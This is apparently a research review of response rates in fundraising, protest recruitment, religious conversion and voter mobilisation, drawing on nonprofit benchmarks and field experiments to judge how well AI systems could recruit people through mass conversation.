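The agency M+R collected newer data, for 2025, from 180 nonprofits, most of them American. The table compares its medians with the Save Darfur rate and the range that Lewis and colleagues give for fundraising letters.

| Act | Rate | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift after a fundraising e-mail | 0.05% | Messages delivered | M+R |
| Gift after a fundraising text | 0.17% | Messages delivered | M+R |
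| Petition or similar act after an e-mail | 1.4% | Messages delivered | M+R |
| Petition or similar act after a text | 2.6% | Messages delivered | M+R |
| Gift straight after such an act | 0.34% | People who had just acted after an e-mail | M+R |
| Gift on a charity's website | 1.6% | Visitors | M+R |
| Gift to the Save Darfur Cause | 0.24% | Members, over at least 300 days | Lewis and colleagues |
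| Gift after a letter | 2–8% | People who received the letter | Lewis and colleagues |

An e-mail asking for a signature or something similar gets 28 times the response of one asking for money, but few of the people who sign go on to give when the next page asks them to. An e-mail asking 100,000 people to sign would produce about 1,400 signatures and then about 5 gifts, while one asking them directly for money would produce about 50 gifts. Signing seems to make people more likely to give, since 0.34% of signers give, compared with 0.05% of people asked directly, but those who sign may have been keener to begin with.

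The rates in the table are hard to compare because their denominators differ. The e-mail rate is per message, and the average subscriber received 31 fundraising e-mails in 2025. At 0.05% per e-mail, 100 subscribers would make about 1.6 gifts a year. People who gave only one-off gifts did so 1.3 times a year on average, so perhaps 1.2% of subscribers gave. E-mail's rate therefore looks about five times lower than the Save Darfur Cause's when counted per message, but about five times higher when counted per person. This conversion is rough because it combines medians from different organisations, and e-mail lists include past donors.

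Another advantage of letters is that charities choose who receives them. Printing and postage cost money, so charities write mainly to likely donors, as the fraudsters in Herley's model concentrate on likely victims. M+R found that each dollar spent on letters to active donors brought in $4.51, compared with $0.90 for lapsed donors and $0.41 for people who had never given. The Save Darfur campaign received more than $1 million by post in the 2008 fiscal year, over eleven times what the Cause raised in 989 days. Some of that difference must come from the choice of recipients, and the $1 million is before subtracting the cost of the letters.

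Advertisers don't have a list of recipients from which to calculate the share who give, so they usually measure the money they get back per dollar spent. For nonprofits in 2025, that was $2.48 for search advertisements and $0.04 for advertisements on TikTok, where one donation cost $590. The search figure may overstate the advertisements' effect, because someone who searches for a charity by name may have been about to give anyway. Ordinary sales records can't distinguish those donations from ones the advertisements caused, but randomised tests can.

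Peer-to-peer texting, in which staff or volunteers text people individually and can answer their replies, is the paid channel closest to parallel conversation. It had the lowest cost per donation of any channel in the M+R data but returned only $0.98 per dollar spent, which suggests the gifts were small. A campaign could therefore use conversation to gain many more donors without raising much more money.

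Response rates also change for reasons unrelated to the message. American public broadcasters lost their federal funding in 2025, and their e-mail revenue rose by 130% although their lists grew by only 12%. They raised $309 per 1,000 fundraising e-mails, while the median for all nonprofits was $54. A public radio station that started using AI to correspond with supporters that year would have seen excellent results even if the AI had no effect.

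### One gift or many

Most first-time donors do not give again the next year. In the M+R data, 24% of people who made their first online gift in 2024 gave again in 2025, compared with 66% of those who had already given in earlier years. At these rates, 1,000 new donors become 240 in the second year and about 160 in the third. Because so many new donors leave, charities keep writing to strangers at a loss, and the few who become regular supporters have to cover the cost of recruiting the rest.

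People who sign up for a monthly gift keep giving for much longer. M+R found that 71% were still giving after a year and a little over half after two. This is partly because the payments continue by default until the donor cancels or the card stops working.

Blackbaud, which sells software to charities, compares the two groups over a longer period, using payment records from 38 large fundraising organisations. Of the donors who started with a single gift in the 2022 fiscal year, 15% were still giving in 2024. For those who started with a recurring gift, the figure is 55% in Blackbaud's *Key Takeaways from the donorCentrics Sustainer Summit* and 50% in Batchelor (2025), *Trends in Nonprofit Individual Giving*, which draws on the same project. Both report average totals of $405 from each recurring donor and $161 from each single-gift donor. A channel that brings in half as many donors can therefore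 raise more money if those donors give on a recurring basis.

Online channels are better at producing single gifts than regular ones. Charity Times' *Seven in ten new regular donors recruited through face-to-face fundraising, survey finds* reports that 104 British charities got half of their new one-off donors through digital channels but seven in ten of their new regular donors through face-to-face fundraising. *Charity Benchmarks Summary Report 2024* (Briggs, 2024) likewise found that the overwhelming majority of donations on charity websites were one-off.

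### Donors who sign up at the door

Fundraisers in the street or at the door usually ask for a monthly gift, and about half of the people who agree stop within a year. Blackbaud's *Key Findings from the 2020 donorCentrics® Sustainer Summit* reports that 48% of these donors were still giving in the thirteenth month in the 2019 fiscal year, the most recent figure for this group alone. The share may be lower now, since the retention rate for all new recurring donors fell from 62% in 2022 to 49% in 2024, according to Batchelor.

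The British evidence is older but similar. UK Fundraising (2010) reported that in most years 48% to 50% of doorstep donors dropped out. Of the about 750,000 people in the data behind that report, 665,271 made at least one payment, so roughly one in nine signed up but gave nothing. Butler (2017), in *Face to face*, called a first-year loss of more than 50% the "norm" and urged charities not to accept it.

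Monthly donors do not have to remember to give or find the time, yet about as many stop as failed to follow through in the exercise studies. Some lose a job or change banks, but many have presumably decided that they did not want to give after all.

Donors who sign up online stay longer than those recruited in person. In its 2022 report, Blackbaud found that 68% of recurring donors from digital channels were still giving in the thirteenth month, 20 percentage points more than the 2019 figure for in-person recruits. The figures come from different years, and the records don't show why they differ. In-person recruits may be younger or poorer, or may have agreed just to end the conversation. Online donors may also have sought out the charity more often, like the Save Darfur members who joined on their own and were more likely to give. If so, people who weren't looking for a charity when an AI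 system contacted them will probably behave more like in-person recruits.

Charities accept the cancellations because face-to-face fundraisers find so many donors. The *F2F Fundraising Benchmarking Report 2025* from CIOF, the British professional body for fundraisers, counted 685,150 sign-ups in 2024, including 283,539 at the door and 35,118 in the street. Most of the others signed up in places such as shops, and 129,029 joined charity lotteries. CIOF expected everyone who signed up to give a total of more than £50 million in their first twelve months, or about £73 each.

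The number of fundraisers limits this method's capacity. CIOF describes a long-standing shortage of people who can do the job, and quotes a British Heart Foundation manager who says the ability to hold a conversation and connect with people is in high demand. Charity directors interviewed by Briggs also complained that agencies could not supply enough sign-ups. An AI system could remove this limit if donors are responding to the conversation, but not if they are responding to a person standing in front of them. Fundraising agencies say the personal meeting is what works, but they have a commercial interest in saying so. Payment records can't separate the two effects, because a doorstep fundraiser provides both the conversation and the meeting. Experiments that compare AI systems with professional fundraisers in text chats test the conversation without the meeting.

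## People who turned up or joined: surveys of protesters and records of converts

Nobody keeps a list of the people on a march the way a charity keeps a list of its donors. To find out how many supporters turn up, researchers have to ask people before a protest whether they plan to go, then ask them afterwards whether they went. Religious conversion is sometimes easier to study because a few churches keep detailed records.

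### Four steps to a demonstration

Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema published the standard study in 1987, on a large Dutch demonstration against the deployment of cruise missiles. They divided participation into four steps. A person must first sympathise with the cause, then be targeted for recruitment, then become motivated to go, and finally overcome any barriers, such as illness or work. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join social movements, reports that 74% of the study's sample opposed the missiles and 4% attended.

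About one in 18 sympathisers therefore attended. If the other 26% of the sample had all become sympathisers and attended at the same rate, turnout would have risen only from 4% to 5.4% of the sample. Doubling the attendance rate among existing sympathisers would have raised turnout to 8%.

A figure of 4% is high for a single event. In surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, only 6–7% of people said they had joined any lawful demonstration in the past year, while 25–26% said they had signed a petition, according to Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*.

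Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) point out that none of the people the Dutch movement failed to target took part. Reaching people is therefore necessary, and it is the step an AI system makes easiest. A campaign's gain from reaching more people would depend on how many sympathisers it had been failing to reach.

Another survey in the textbook chapter suggests why people who support a cause may not act on it. In 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led more than 150,000 residents to leave their homes temporarily. Some of them formed an organisation to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the clean-up. Of the residents who agreed with these goals, 13% took part in its activities. Walsh and Warland asked the other 87% why they had not. The table sorts their answers by the step at which each person seems to have dropped out, though a few answers, such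 as "social pressures", could fit other steps.

| Step | Reasons given | Share of those who did not take part | Share of all sympathisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reached | Did not know of the organisation (26%), never invited (8%) | 34% | 30% |
| Not motivated | Opposed to joining groups (9%), disagreed with tactics (6%), felt powerless (5%), thought others could do it (5%), denied the problem was serious (4%), social pressures (2%), issue too technical (2%) | 33% | 29% |
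| Held back by barriers | Family and personal preoccupations (18%), economic pressures (7%) | 25% | 22% |
| Other | | 8% | 7% |

The organisation had thus reached about 70% of its sympathisers, and between 18% and 19% of those took part. If it had reached the rest and the same share had taken part, participation would have risen from 13% to about 18.5%, a relative gain of about 40%. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because people who live near a damaged reactor and have never heard of the local campaign against it are unlikely to be its keenest supporters. The reasons are also self-reported, and it is easier for people to say they were busy than to admit they didn't care enough.

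The chapter calls all of the 87% free riders, meaning people who enjoy the results of a campaign without contributing to it. But only 5% of them said they didn't contribute because others could do the work.

Some people who intend to sign a petition never do. In a later Dutch study, also about cruise missiles, Oegema and Klandermans found that 18.2% of those who intended to sign a petition had changed their minds several months later. Of those who had not changed their minds, 14.8% still didn't sign. That leaves about 70% who did, which is not much better than in the exercise studies, even though signing takes little effort. Perfect reminders could have raised the 70% to 82% at most, and perhaps not that far. Weak commitment and a lack of contact with others who had signed distinguished the people who failed to sign. Those who changed their minds mostly lacked support from the people around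 them.

### Networks and motivation at different stages

Van Laer (2017), in *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, looked for the same pattern among 2,100 potential and actual participants in a national climate demonstration in Belgium. Such studies are rare because it is hard to find potential participants before an event and survey them again afterward. Van Laer concluded that personal networks and motivation play distinct roles at different stages.

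Mercea, Gonzalez Santos and Hoffmann (2024), in *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants*, summarise what this line of research found at each stage. Anger about the issue and a belief that their own efforts counted brought people into the pool of potential participants. People in that pool were more willing to go if they belonged to organisations, had friends, family or acquaintances who linked them to the protest, and believed that a group could succeed. Whether they actually went depended on motivation and networks together.

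If that is right, an AI system should be most useful early in the process, when it can explain an issue, make someone angry about it and suggest that their presence would matter. At the next stage, people seem to need others around them who are involved, and an AI system can at most introduce them to each other.

Mercea and colleagues also surveyed the general population in Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom. They compared people who had protested, people who would consider it but never had, and people who would not. Some characteristics became steadily more common from one group to the next. Others distinguished people who would not protest from the other two groups, but did not distinguish those two from each other. A campaign could use this second kind to choose whom to contact, but not to predict which of them will come. Because the survey compares different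 people at one time, it can't show what share of willing people go on to protest.

### Being asked, and asking others

The sociologists Schussman and Soule wrote, "Individuals rarely participate in social movement activities unless they are asked to do so." Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, quote this as representing a near-consensus. The evidence for it is narrower than the number of publications suggests, because six of the studies the paper cites use the same American survey from 1990.

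Chaeyoon Lim, in one of the six, disputes the size of the effect, finding that the people who get asked are also those most likely to protest anyway. After Lim allowed for this, being asked still made a difference, but a smaller one than earlier studies had found. Organisers have good reason to be selective. Klandermans notes that they tend to start with people they know, and that this is often enough. De Vydt and Walgrave (2023), in *Protest participation propensity cues and selective recruitment*, call inviting only those who seem likely to agree "rational prospecting". They studied it directly by asking potential recruiters, before a Belgian labour demonstration, about the political views of specific people the recruiters knew.

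A volunteer who asks six well-chosen friends will therefore get a higher rate of agreement than an AI system that asks everybody equally well.

Walgrave and Wouters surveyed more than 7,000 participants in 48 demonstrations in seven European countries between 2008 and 2011 to study those who ask others to join. The most active recruiters were committed to the cause and moved in circles where others were likely to join. Participants invited by a close friend or relative passed the invitation on to fewer different people than those invited by an acquaintance or a fellow member of an organisation.

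This affects *b*, the average number of further participants that each participant brings in. Close friends may be the best at getting someone to march, but the people they recruit may be less likely to invite others, so acquaintances might convert fewer people and still start longer chains of invitations. Nobody on these marches had received a personal invitation from an AI system, so it is unclear whether such recruits would behave like those recruited by an acquaintance or would keep quiet about how they were recruited. Inviting others means publicly endorsing the cause, which may be harder for someone who has no friends in it.

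A survey at a demonstration also misses everyone who was invited but stayed at home. It can show how participants heard about the event and whom they invited, but not how often an invitation leads someone to attend.

### The applicants who went to Mississippi

Doug McAdam compared volunteers who took part in Freedom Summer with "no-shows", students who applied but never went. The 1964 project brought college students from across the United States to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote. The work was dangerous, and three of the project's workers were murdered that June.

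Both groups had applied, so both had reached the agreement stage of the funnel. Mercea and colleagues recount McAdam's argument that differences in belief could hardly explain who dropped out after that. The most important difference was whether applicants had a tie to someone who was going or was otherwise involved in the civil rights movement, according to *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (2013), a post by the sociologist Sean Everton.

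Volunteers were also more likely than no-shows to have already been active in a movement or civic organisation, and 90% of them had been. In a later analysis, however, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen found that past membership was associated with later involvement only if the person had come to see activism as part of who they were and had social ties that reinforced this.

Few volunteers had much to keep them at home. Only 22% had full-time jobs, and most of those were teachers with the summer off. Fewer than 10% were married, and 2% were parents. But most students who applied presumably had no spouse or children, so the marriage and parenthood figures may reflect who applies to such a project more than who drops out.

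In McAdam's account, personal ties help keep applicants committed partly because backing out has social consequences. A student who has told a friend "see you in Mississippi" has to explain a change of mind to that friend, while someone who has told a chatbot the same thing can close the window. An AI system could put applicants in touch with one another early on, so that each would have to explain backing out to someone. It would then be acting as an organiser, and its skill at persuasion might hardly matter.

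### Crowds that assemble online

Social media was supposed to make ties to activist organisations less necessary, and some researchers describe recent protests as "crowds of individuals" who come without any. Mercea and colleagues review several studies of this. Sebastián Valenzuela found that people who use social media to get political information, express opinions and join causes are more likely to take part in street protests, even after accounting for their grievances, values and resources. Another team found that posting about protests correlates strongly with attending them.

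Correlations like these can't show whether social media use leads people to protest. Someone who has already decided to go is likely to post about it, and someone with politically active friends will see more posts and also receive more invitations. Much of the research on online mobilisation suggests that social media works by connecting people with highly motivated others, who then press them to come. If so, online mobilisation still depends on personal ties, though the ties may be newer and weaker.

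An experiment avoids the problem of which came first. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021) studied the global climate strike of 20 September 2019 in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne. Organisers had announced the strike weeks ahead, including on social media. School pupils had led the earlier strikes, but this time the organisers explicitly invited adults of all ages, so many adults had little idea how many others would come. The researchers could therefore change their expectations by giving them information. Adults who expected a bigger protest were less likely to attend.

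Klandermans expects the opposite. In his account, people who think few others will come see no point in going, so expecting a low turnout helps produce one. Both could be true at different sizes. People may skip a rally of twelve because it looks hopeless, or one of 100,000 because it doesn't seem to need one more person, and the German strikes were very large. "Everyone is going" is an obvious thing for an automated recruiter to tell a million people, but at least for big events, it may keep some of them at home.

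### A stranger at the door and a friend's living room

The most quoted figures on religious recruitment come from *Networks of Faith*, a 1980 paper by Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge. The Mormon church (the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints) gave them its data on all missionaries in Washington State in 1976 and 1977. Everton's post reproduces the main results.

| How the missionaries met the person | Contacts that led to a conversion |
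|---|---|
| Calling at the door | 0.1% |
| Referral by a member, without using the member's name | 7% |
| Referral by a member, using the member's name | 8% |
| Meeting in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | About 50% |

The last rate is 500 times the first. These figures don't establish many readers' conclusion that a friend's home is an extraordinarily good place to change someone's mind. Their other conclusion, that approaching strangers is a waste of time, may be sound.

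An invented example shows why. Suppose that two people in every thousand are ready to become Mormons, that half of those will convert if they meet a missionary anywhere, and that nobody else will. Missionaries who knock on every door will convert one person in a thousand. If members can tell which of their friends are ready and invite only those, half of the guests will convert. These two rates match both ends of the table, even though meeting in a living room has no effect in this example.

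The actual guests were certainly some way towards converting already. Stark (1998), in *The Basis of Mormon Success*, repeats the figures and adds that missionaries often become involved once friends or relatives have brought a person to "a serious level of interest". The two rates therefore start at different points in the funnel, since a call at the door is first contact and an evening at a friend's home comes after months of conversation not included in the table. Everton's post mentions an article in the church's official magazine that told members to build close friendships with non-Mormons first, avoiding or playing down religion, and to bring up their own faith only later. If a member befriends ten people this way and invites only the one who shows interest, a 50% rate per evening becomes a 5% rate per friendship.

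The two middle rows help separate the explanations. When missionaries withheld the name of the member who had referred someone, that person had no obvious reason to see them as anything but strangers. Yet the rate was 7%, about 70 times that for ordinary calls. Giving the name raised it by only one percentage point. Most of the advantage of a referral therefore seems to come from who the person is, including whatever a Mormon friend had already told them, and very little from mentioning the friend. The remaining sevenfold difference between a referral and a meeting in a member's home could come from the setting, the friend's presence, further selection of the most interested people, or all three.

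The prospects for parallel conversation depend heavily on which explanation is right. If door-to-door contact converts few people mainly because so few are interested, an AI system could talk to a million people and refer the interested ones to human missionaries, much as a member refers a friend. Even a 0.1% conversion rate would yield 1,000 converts. But if people convert because they have come to like and trust particular Mormons, the AI system would have to find a substitute for those friendships, and its rate with strangers could easily be below 0.1%. A text message is also easier to ignore than two young people on the doorstep. Records can't be used to tell which explanation is right because members chose whom to invite. Testing them would require an experiment that randomly assigns how people are asked, as some studies of charity and voting have done.

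### How strong is the law?

Everton thinks that recruitment through social ties is as close to a law as sociology has. His first example is the early history of the Unification Church in America, whose members outsiders called Moonies. Young Oon Kim, a former professor who brought the movement to California from Korea, spoke at public events but won no converts there. Her first three converts were close friends, one of whom had been her landlady. Their husbands followed, and then friends from work, old friends and relatives. John Lofland and Stark, who observed the group, also met people who sympathised with its teachings but did not join because they had many ties to people who disapproved. Because these people were clearly interested, their not joining is better evidence for the influence of ties than the missionary table is.

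Other evidence for the law counts only the people who joined. About 85% of Presbyterians in one survey said they had joined their congregation because they already knew a member, and studies of extremists report similar shares. These figures don't show what share of people with ties join. Nearly everyone in a Presbyterian town knows a Presbyterian, and most of those people never join the church. Finding out whether ties make joining more likely also requires counting the people with ties who did not join.

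Some religious groups, however, have recruited strangers. Everton's *Networks and Religion* mentions the Hare Krishnas, who had to recruit in public places because they required members to cut their outside ties. Everton also cites a study by Vala and O'Brien which found that China's illegal house churches recruited many people outside members' networks, although a later study reports that 90% of rural Chinese Christians first encountered the religion through someone they knew.

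The Mormons themselves are the most striking exception. In 1837 a handful of missionaries landed in Liverpool and began preaching to the public in a chapel in the mill town of Preston. By the end of the year they had baptised several hundred people. Britain had more than 30,000 Mormons by 1850, more than half of the world total. Stark attributes this to the poverty of the industrial towns, free seats in a country where most churches charged for pews, and the prospect of emigrating to America on ships the church had chartered. Personal ties must have helped the movement spread once it had local converts, but the first missionaries were preaching to strangers, so strangers may respond in large numbers when an offer meets an urgent need.

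### Joining and staying

Unification Church workshops are a later stage than a public talk, because anyone who attends has already agreed to give the group some time. The British sociologist Eileen Barker, best known for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), found that about 10% of those who attended joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. These rates exclude people who turned down an invitation to a workshop, so the overall rate from first contact must have been far lower.

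Ties also influence who stays. Stark and Bainbridge studied a small group that expected the world to end soon. Of the members closely related to its leaders, 14% left, compared with 25% of those related only to the leaders' relatives, for instance by marriage, and two thirds of those with no relatives in the group. The relatives may have believed more firmly, but they also had more to lose, because leaving the faith also meant leaving their family. If an AI system recruited strangers, they would start out like the last group, with no relatives among the members.

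People can also be members and take little part. American surveys between 1972 and 1994 included 430 people who called themselves Mormons, and only 239 of them (56%) attended church every week. Stark argues that the church benefits from demanding so much, because the demands discourage people who would take part half-heartedly. Making it as easy as possible to join would remove this deterrent and might leave the church larger but weaker.

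Congregations can also gain members faster than they can absorb them. Stark reports that Mormon mission leaders in many countries, including most of Latin America, were trying to limit the rate of conversion so that new members with little instruction would not overwhelm local congregations. Unpaid members do nearly all the work of teaching and looking after newcomers.

Missionary work also changes the missionaries. In 1994 the Mormon church had 48,567 missionaries, most under 21, who typically served for two years at their own or their families' expense. Stark suggests that a mission may do more to strengthen their commitment than to win converts. Leaving the church would feel to them like letting down the people they had persuaded to join. A church that handed this work to an AI system would save a lot of labour, but it would need another way to build that commitment.

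## Field experiments on asking by message, by phone and in person

Random assignment removes the main weakness of the missionary records, in which church members chose whom to invite home. If researchers randomly choose who gets a visit and who gets a message, the two groups differ only by chance, so a large difference in what they do must come from how they were asked. Researchers have run such experiments on small favours, voting and donations, and one team has run one on attending a protest. In all of these experiments, people rather than AI systems made the requests or wrote the messages.

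### Favours asked of strangers and friends

In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had 45 students at a Canadian university each ask ten strangers to fill in a personality questionnaire. Of the 260 strangers approached on campus, about 72% agreed. Of the 190 who got an e-mail with similar wording, four (about 2%) completed the form. The students had expected about half to say yes, whether asked in person or by e-mail.

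That 34-fold difference arose partly because unopened e-mails counted as refusals. A second experiment came closer to comparing people who had at least considered the request. Sixty requesters asked strangers who had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for $1 to correct a document as well, unpaid. In person, 78% agreed, compared with 35% by e-mail, a little over a twofold difference. The task was different, and the 35% is based on only 44 people, because the other 166 who received the e-mail never did the paid questionnaire. Still, the two results together suggest that most people asked by e-mail never consider the request, and improving the conversation can't win back people who never reply.

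Strangers in the second experiment also trusted the requesters more in person, which the requesters had not predicted. Roghanizad and Bohns conclude that people who send such e-mails don't realise how suspicious the e-mails look. Their analysis explains why senders misjudge the response, but it doesn't establish that distrust causes the lower response to e-mail. People also said that refusing someone in person was somewhat more uncomfortable, so embarrassment may account for part of the difference.

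Roghanizad and Bohns later studied requests between friends, with 490 requesters and 1,490 respondents, according to Carrier Management (2021). *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that in the first part, each requester asked five friends to proofread half a page, using one of five channels: a meeting, a video call, an audio call, a video message or an audio message. Meetings produced significantly more agreement than any other channel. In the second part, audio and video calls both did better than e-mail. Reynolds gives the order of the channels but not the agreement rates.

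Asking friends in person worked better than asking them by video, even though friends on a video call have no doubt about who is asking. The advantage of asking in person therefore can't come only from proving one's identity.

Conrads and Reggiani (2014), in *The Effect of Communication Channels*, tested whether promises made in person are kept less often, as they might be if people agreed just to end an awkward moment. They asked for unpaid help face to face, by phone and through two kinds of computer message. People made more promises face to face and by phone, and kept them about as often as promises made by computer. LSE's summary of the experiment, *People are more likely to promise to help you*, reports that people kept 36% of promises made by chat and e-mail and 51% of those made by phone, a difference that could be due to chance.

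The paper's abstract links the extra promises to lower anonymity, while the LSE summary emphasises that the exchange was live. A chat with an AI system is live but anonymous, so it should do about as badly as e-mail if anonymity is what matters, and better if live exchange matters.

### Votes per visit, call and text

Voting takes more effort than most favours, and American public records show who voted, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say they did. In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen reanalysed 240 American experiments. The table shows their estimates for national general elections, in percentage points of turnout. For visits and calls, the last column is the effect on people reached multiplied by the share that campaigns typically reach.

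| Method | Effect per person reached | Share reached | Effect per person targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit at the door | 3.05 | 25–30% | 0.8–0.9 |
| Call from a volunteer | 2.28 | 10–12% | 0.2–0.3 |
| Call from a paid caller | 0.74 | 6% | 0.04 |
| Text from an unknown sender | | | 0.22 |
| Text from an organisation the person signed up with | | | 0.68 |
| Ordinary letter | | | 0.28 |
| Letter using social pressure | | | 1.38 |

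Unlike stage rates, these effects leave out the many people who would have voted anyway.

A volunteer's call raises turnout about ten times as much as a text from a stranger if the person picks up, but so few people pick up that calls and texts have about the same effect per person targeted. Door visits are still about four times as effective as those texts per person targeted. Effects are larger in local elections and primaries, where fewer people would otherwise vote and fewer campaigns contact voters. In these elections, a visit raises turnout by 4.58 percentage points among people reached, and a text from an unknown sender raises it by 0.58 points among people targeted.

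Social-pressure letters, which typically remind people that whether they voted is a matter of public record, are the most effective method in the table per person targeted. They work about five times as well as ordinary letters, and Mann and Haenschen calculate that canvassers would have to reach more than 45% of the people on their list to match them.

Volunteer callers had three times the effect of paid callers. This may be because their conversations were better, in which case a good AI caller could also do better than a paid one. But volunteers also call because they care about the election, and people may respond to that.

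Some of these estimates are uncertain. The one for texts from unknown senders in national elections comes from only four experiments, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.39 points. Many of the canvassing and telephone experiments are old. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* pools experiments from six countries and finds considerable uncertainty about the effect of visits there. It also finds no strong relationship between turnout and the size of the effect in Europe or America, so the difference between big and small American elections may be less reliable than it looks.

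Mann and Haenschen do not cover e-mail. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in the Facebook study described next, found e-mailed appeals to vote ineffective.

### Friends' faces on Facebook

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a message at the top of their news feed. The message encouraged them to vote, linked to information about polling places, and had an "I Voted" button, with the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 other users saw the same message without the faces, and about 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

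The message with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message, while the message without faces raised it by 0.00 points. So few users saw the version without faces that it could still have had an effect of up to about half a point, but turnout was also 0.39 points higher among users who saw the faces than among those who saw the message without them.

The message also affected people's friends. For each close friend who saw the faces, a person was 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Close friends, identified by how often they interacted on the site, made up only 7% of friendships, but Bond and colleagues found no effect on voting through anyone else. They estimate that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. They think it plausible that some of this influence happened in person, where Facebook could not record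 it.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. They estimated a direct effect of 0.24 points, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.44, and about two extra votes among close friends for each person moved directly. The direct effect was distinguishable from zero only after they controlled for who had voted in 2010. The message at the top of the page spread the effect further, but posts in the news feed saying that a friend had voted did not.

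A single message produced hundreds of thousands of votes, even though it changed the behaviour of very few of the people who saw it. An AI system could easily send such messages, but it would need to know who each recipient's friends are, and some of those friends would need to have acted already. A new cause that contacts strangers does not know who their friends are, and none of those friends have acted yet.

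### Effect per contact and effect per euro

Facebook advertising can also raise money. Adena and Hager (2020) worked with Save the Children in Germany for *Does online fundraising increase charitable giving?* They randomly assigned 7,686 postal codes to either a two-week Facebook fundraising video campaign in November 2017 or no campaign. They then counted all donations to the charity until the end of the year, including those from people who never clicked on the video.

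The campaign cost €33,700 and reached 1.9 million people. It brought in an estimated €47,726 in extra donations, though the 90% confidence interval runs from about €5,000 to €91,000. The estimates imply about 570 extra gifts, or one for every 3,300 people reached.

Adena and Hager compare this with a postal campaign. The same money would have paid for about 80,000 letters to the general public. They assume that 0.5% of recipients would respond, with an average gift of €87.

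| | Facebook videos | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,900,000 | 80,000 |
| Gifts | about 570 | 400 |
| Gifts per 10,000 people contacted | 3 | 50 |
| Money raised | €47,726 | €34,800 |
| Money raised per euro spent | about €1.40 | about €1.00 |

A letter is about 17 times as likely as the video to produce a gift but costs about 24 times as much per person, so the video raises more per euro. That ranking could change, because the video's effect is uncertain and the letter's response rate is assumed. If anything, the assumed rate is too high, since Adena and Hager cite an experiment in which a standard letter got a response rate of 0.34%.

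A campaign can increase donations to one charity without increasing donations overall. Adena and Hager also had data on online giving to 23 similar charities. In the areas with the campaign, those charities appeared to lose between €25 and €59 per million inhabitants per day, while Save the Children gained about €18. Only the €59 estimate was statistically significant, and only weakly, so the loss may not be real. If it is real, the campaign mostly moved money between charities. An AI system that talks to millions of donors could do the same on a larger scale.

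Clicks were a poor predictor of donations. Half of the campaign used a video meant to arouse empathy, and the other half used one about the charity's effectiveness. The empathy video got more clicks and held people's attention longer, but by the end of the year there was no detectable difference in donations.

The same arithmetic applies to voting. In national elections, a text from an unknown sender has about a quarter of the effect of an attempted door visit, so texting produces more votes per dollar if a text costs less than a quarter as much, which it almost certainly does. A campaign that can visit 50,000 homes and text a million people would gain about 420 votes from the visits and about 2,200 from the texts.

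This advantage lasts only while people keep responding. Professional call centres reached 36% of the people they tried in 1997 but only 6% in 2018. If each conversation had the same effect, each extra vote took six times as many calls in 2018. Vote Forward, whose volunteers write letters to voters, reports a sharper drop in its *2025 Results*. In its 2025 political campaign, letters were highly effective among people who had been on its 2024 list but received no letter that year, and had no effect on those who had received one. There was no sign that the second letter annoyed anyone.

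Lower costs can make up for a weaker response, but not if nobody responds. If many groups use AI systems to contact the same people, their messages could be cheap but have no effect, even if the first group to try it did very well.

### Paying students to attend a march

Protesters in Hong Kong marched every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, offered randomly chosen university students HK$350, about US$45, to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march. The task took about five minutes but required students to be at the march. A comparison group could earn a similar amount by counting passengers in the metro on another weekend. The analysis covers 849 students who answered surveys over the following year.

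The researchers also varied how many of a student's classmates got the offer. They grouped students by subject and year of study, and made the offer to none, 1%, 50% or 75% of the participants in each group.

The offer increased attendance in 2017 whether or not classmates received it too. A year later, students who had received it were still more likely to march, but only if at least half of their group had also received it, so attending once was not enough to make someone a regular protester. Students in groups with many offers formed more and stronger new friendships with politically active people, and were by far the most likely to carry out their plans to attend. Bursztyn and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the students' political views had changed, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change.

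An earlier study by members of the same team found that, as in the German climate strikes, Hong Kong students were less likely to march when they learned that more people would attend. They seem to be more likely to march when their classmates do, perhaps because going with a friend is more enjoyable and easier to arrange. Recruiters would therefore do better to tell people which of their friends are going than to tell them the expected turnout.

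The researchers recruited participants by e-mail, made the offer in an online survey and sent the instructions by e-mail, so remote messages were enough to get some students to attend a protest. But the messages came from researchers who were running a regular survey at the students' own university, and the marches were legal and had always been peaceful. People would be far more suspicious of a stranger offering money to attend a banned march. The students also reported their own attendance, though those who wanted the payment had to upload crowd information from the march.

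The result suggests that an AI system should recruit several people at a time from groups who already see one another every week. A million conversations spread evenly across a country might produce a crowd once, but few people who keep turning out. Noam Yuchtman, one of the study's authors, told the American Economic Association that social media might help hold such groups together, but the experiment did not test this.

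### What in-person contact supplies

Someone who asks in person puts social pressure on the other person, lets both sides check who they are dealing with, and may offer practical help such as a lift. None of these experiments varied all three separately, but they give some idea of which a remote conversation could supply.

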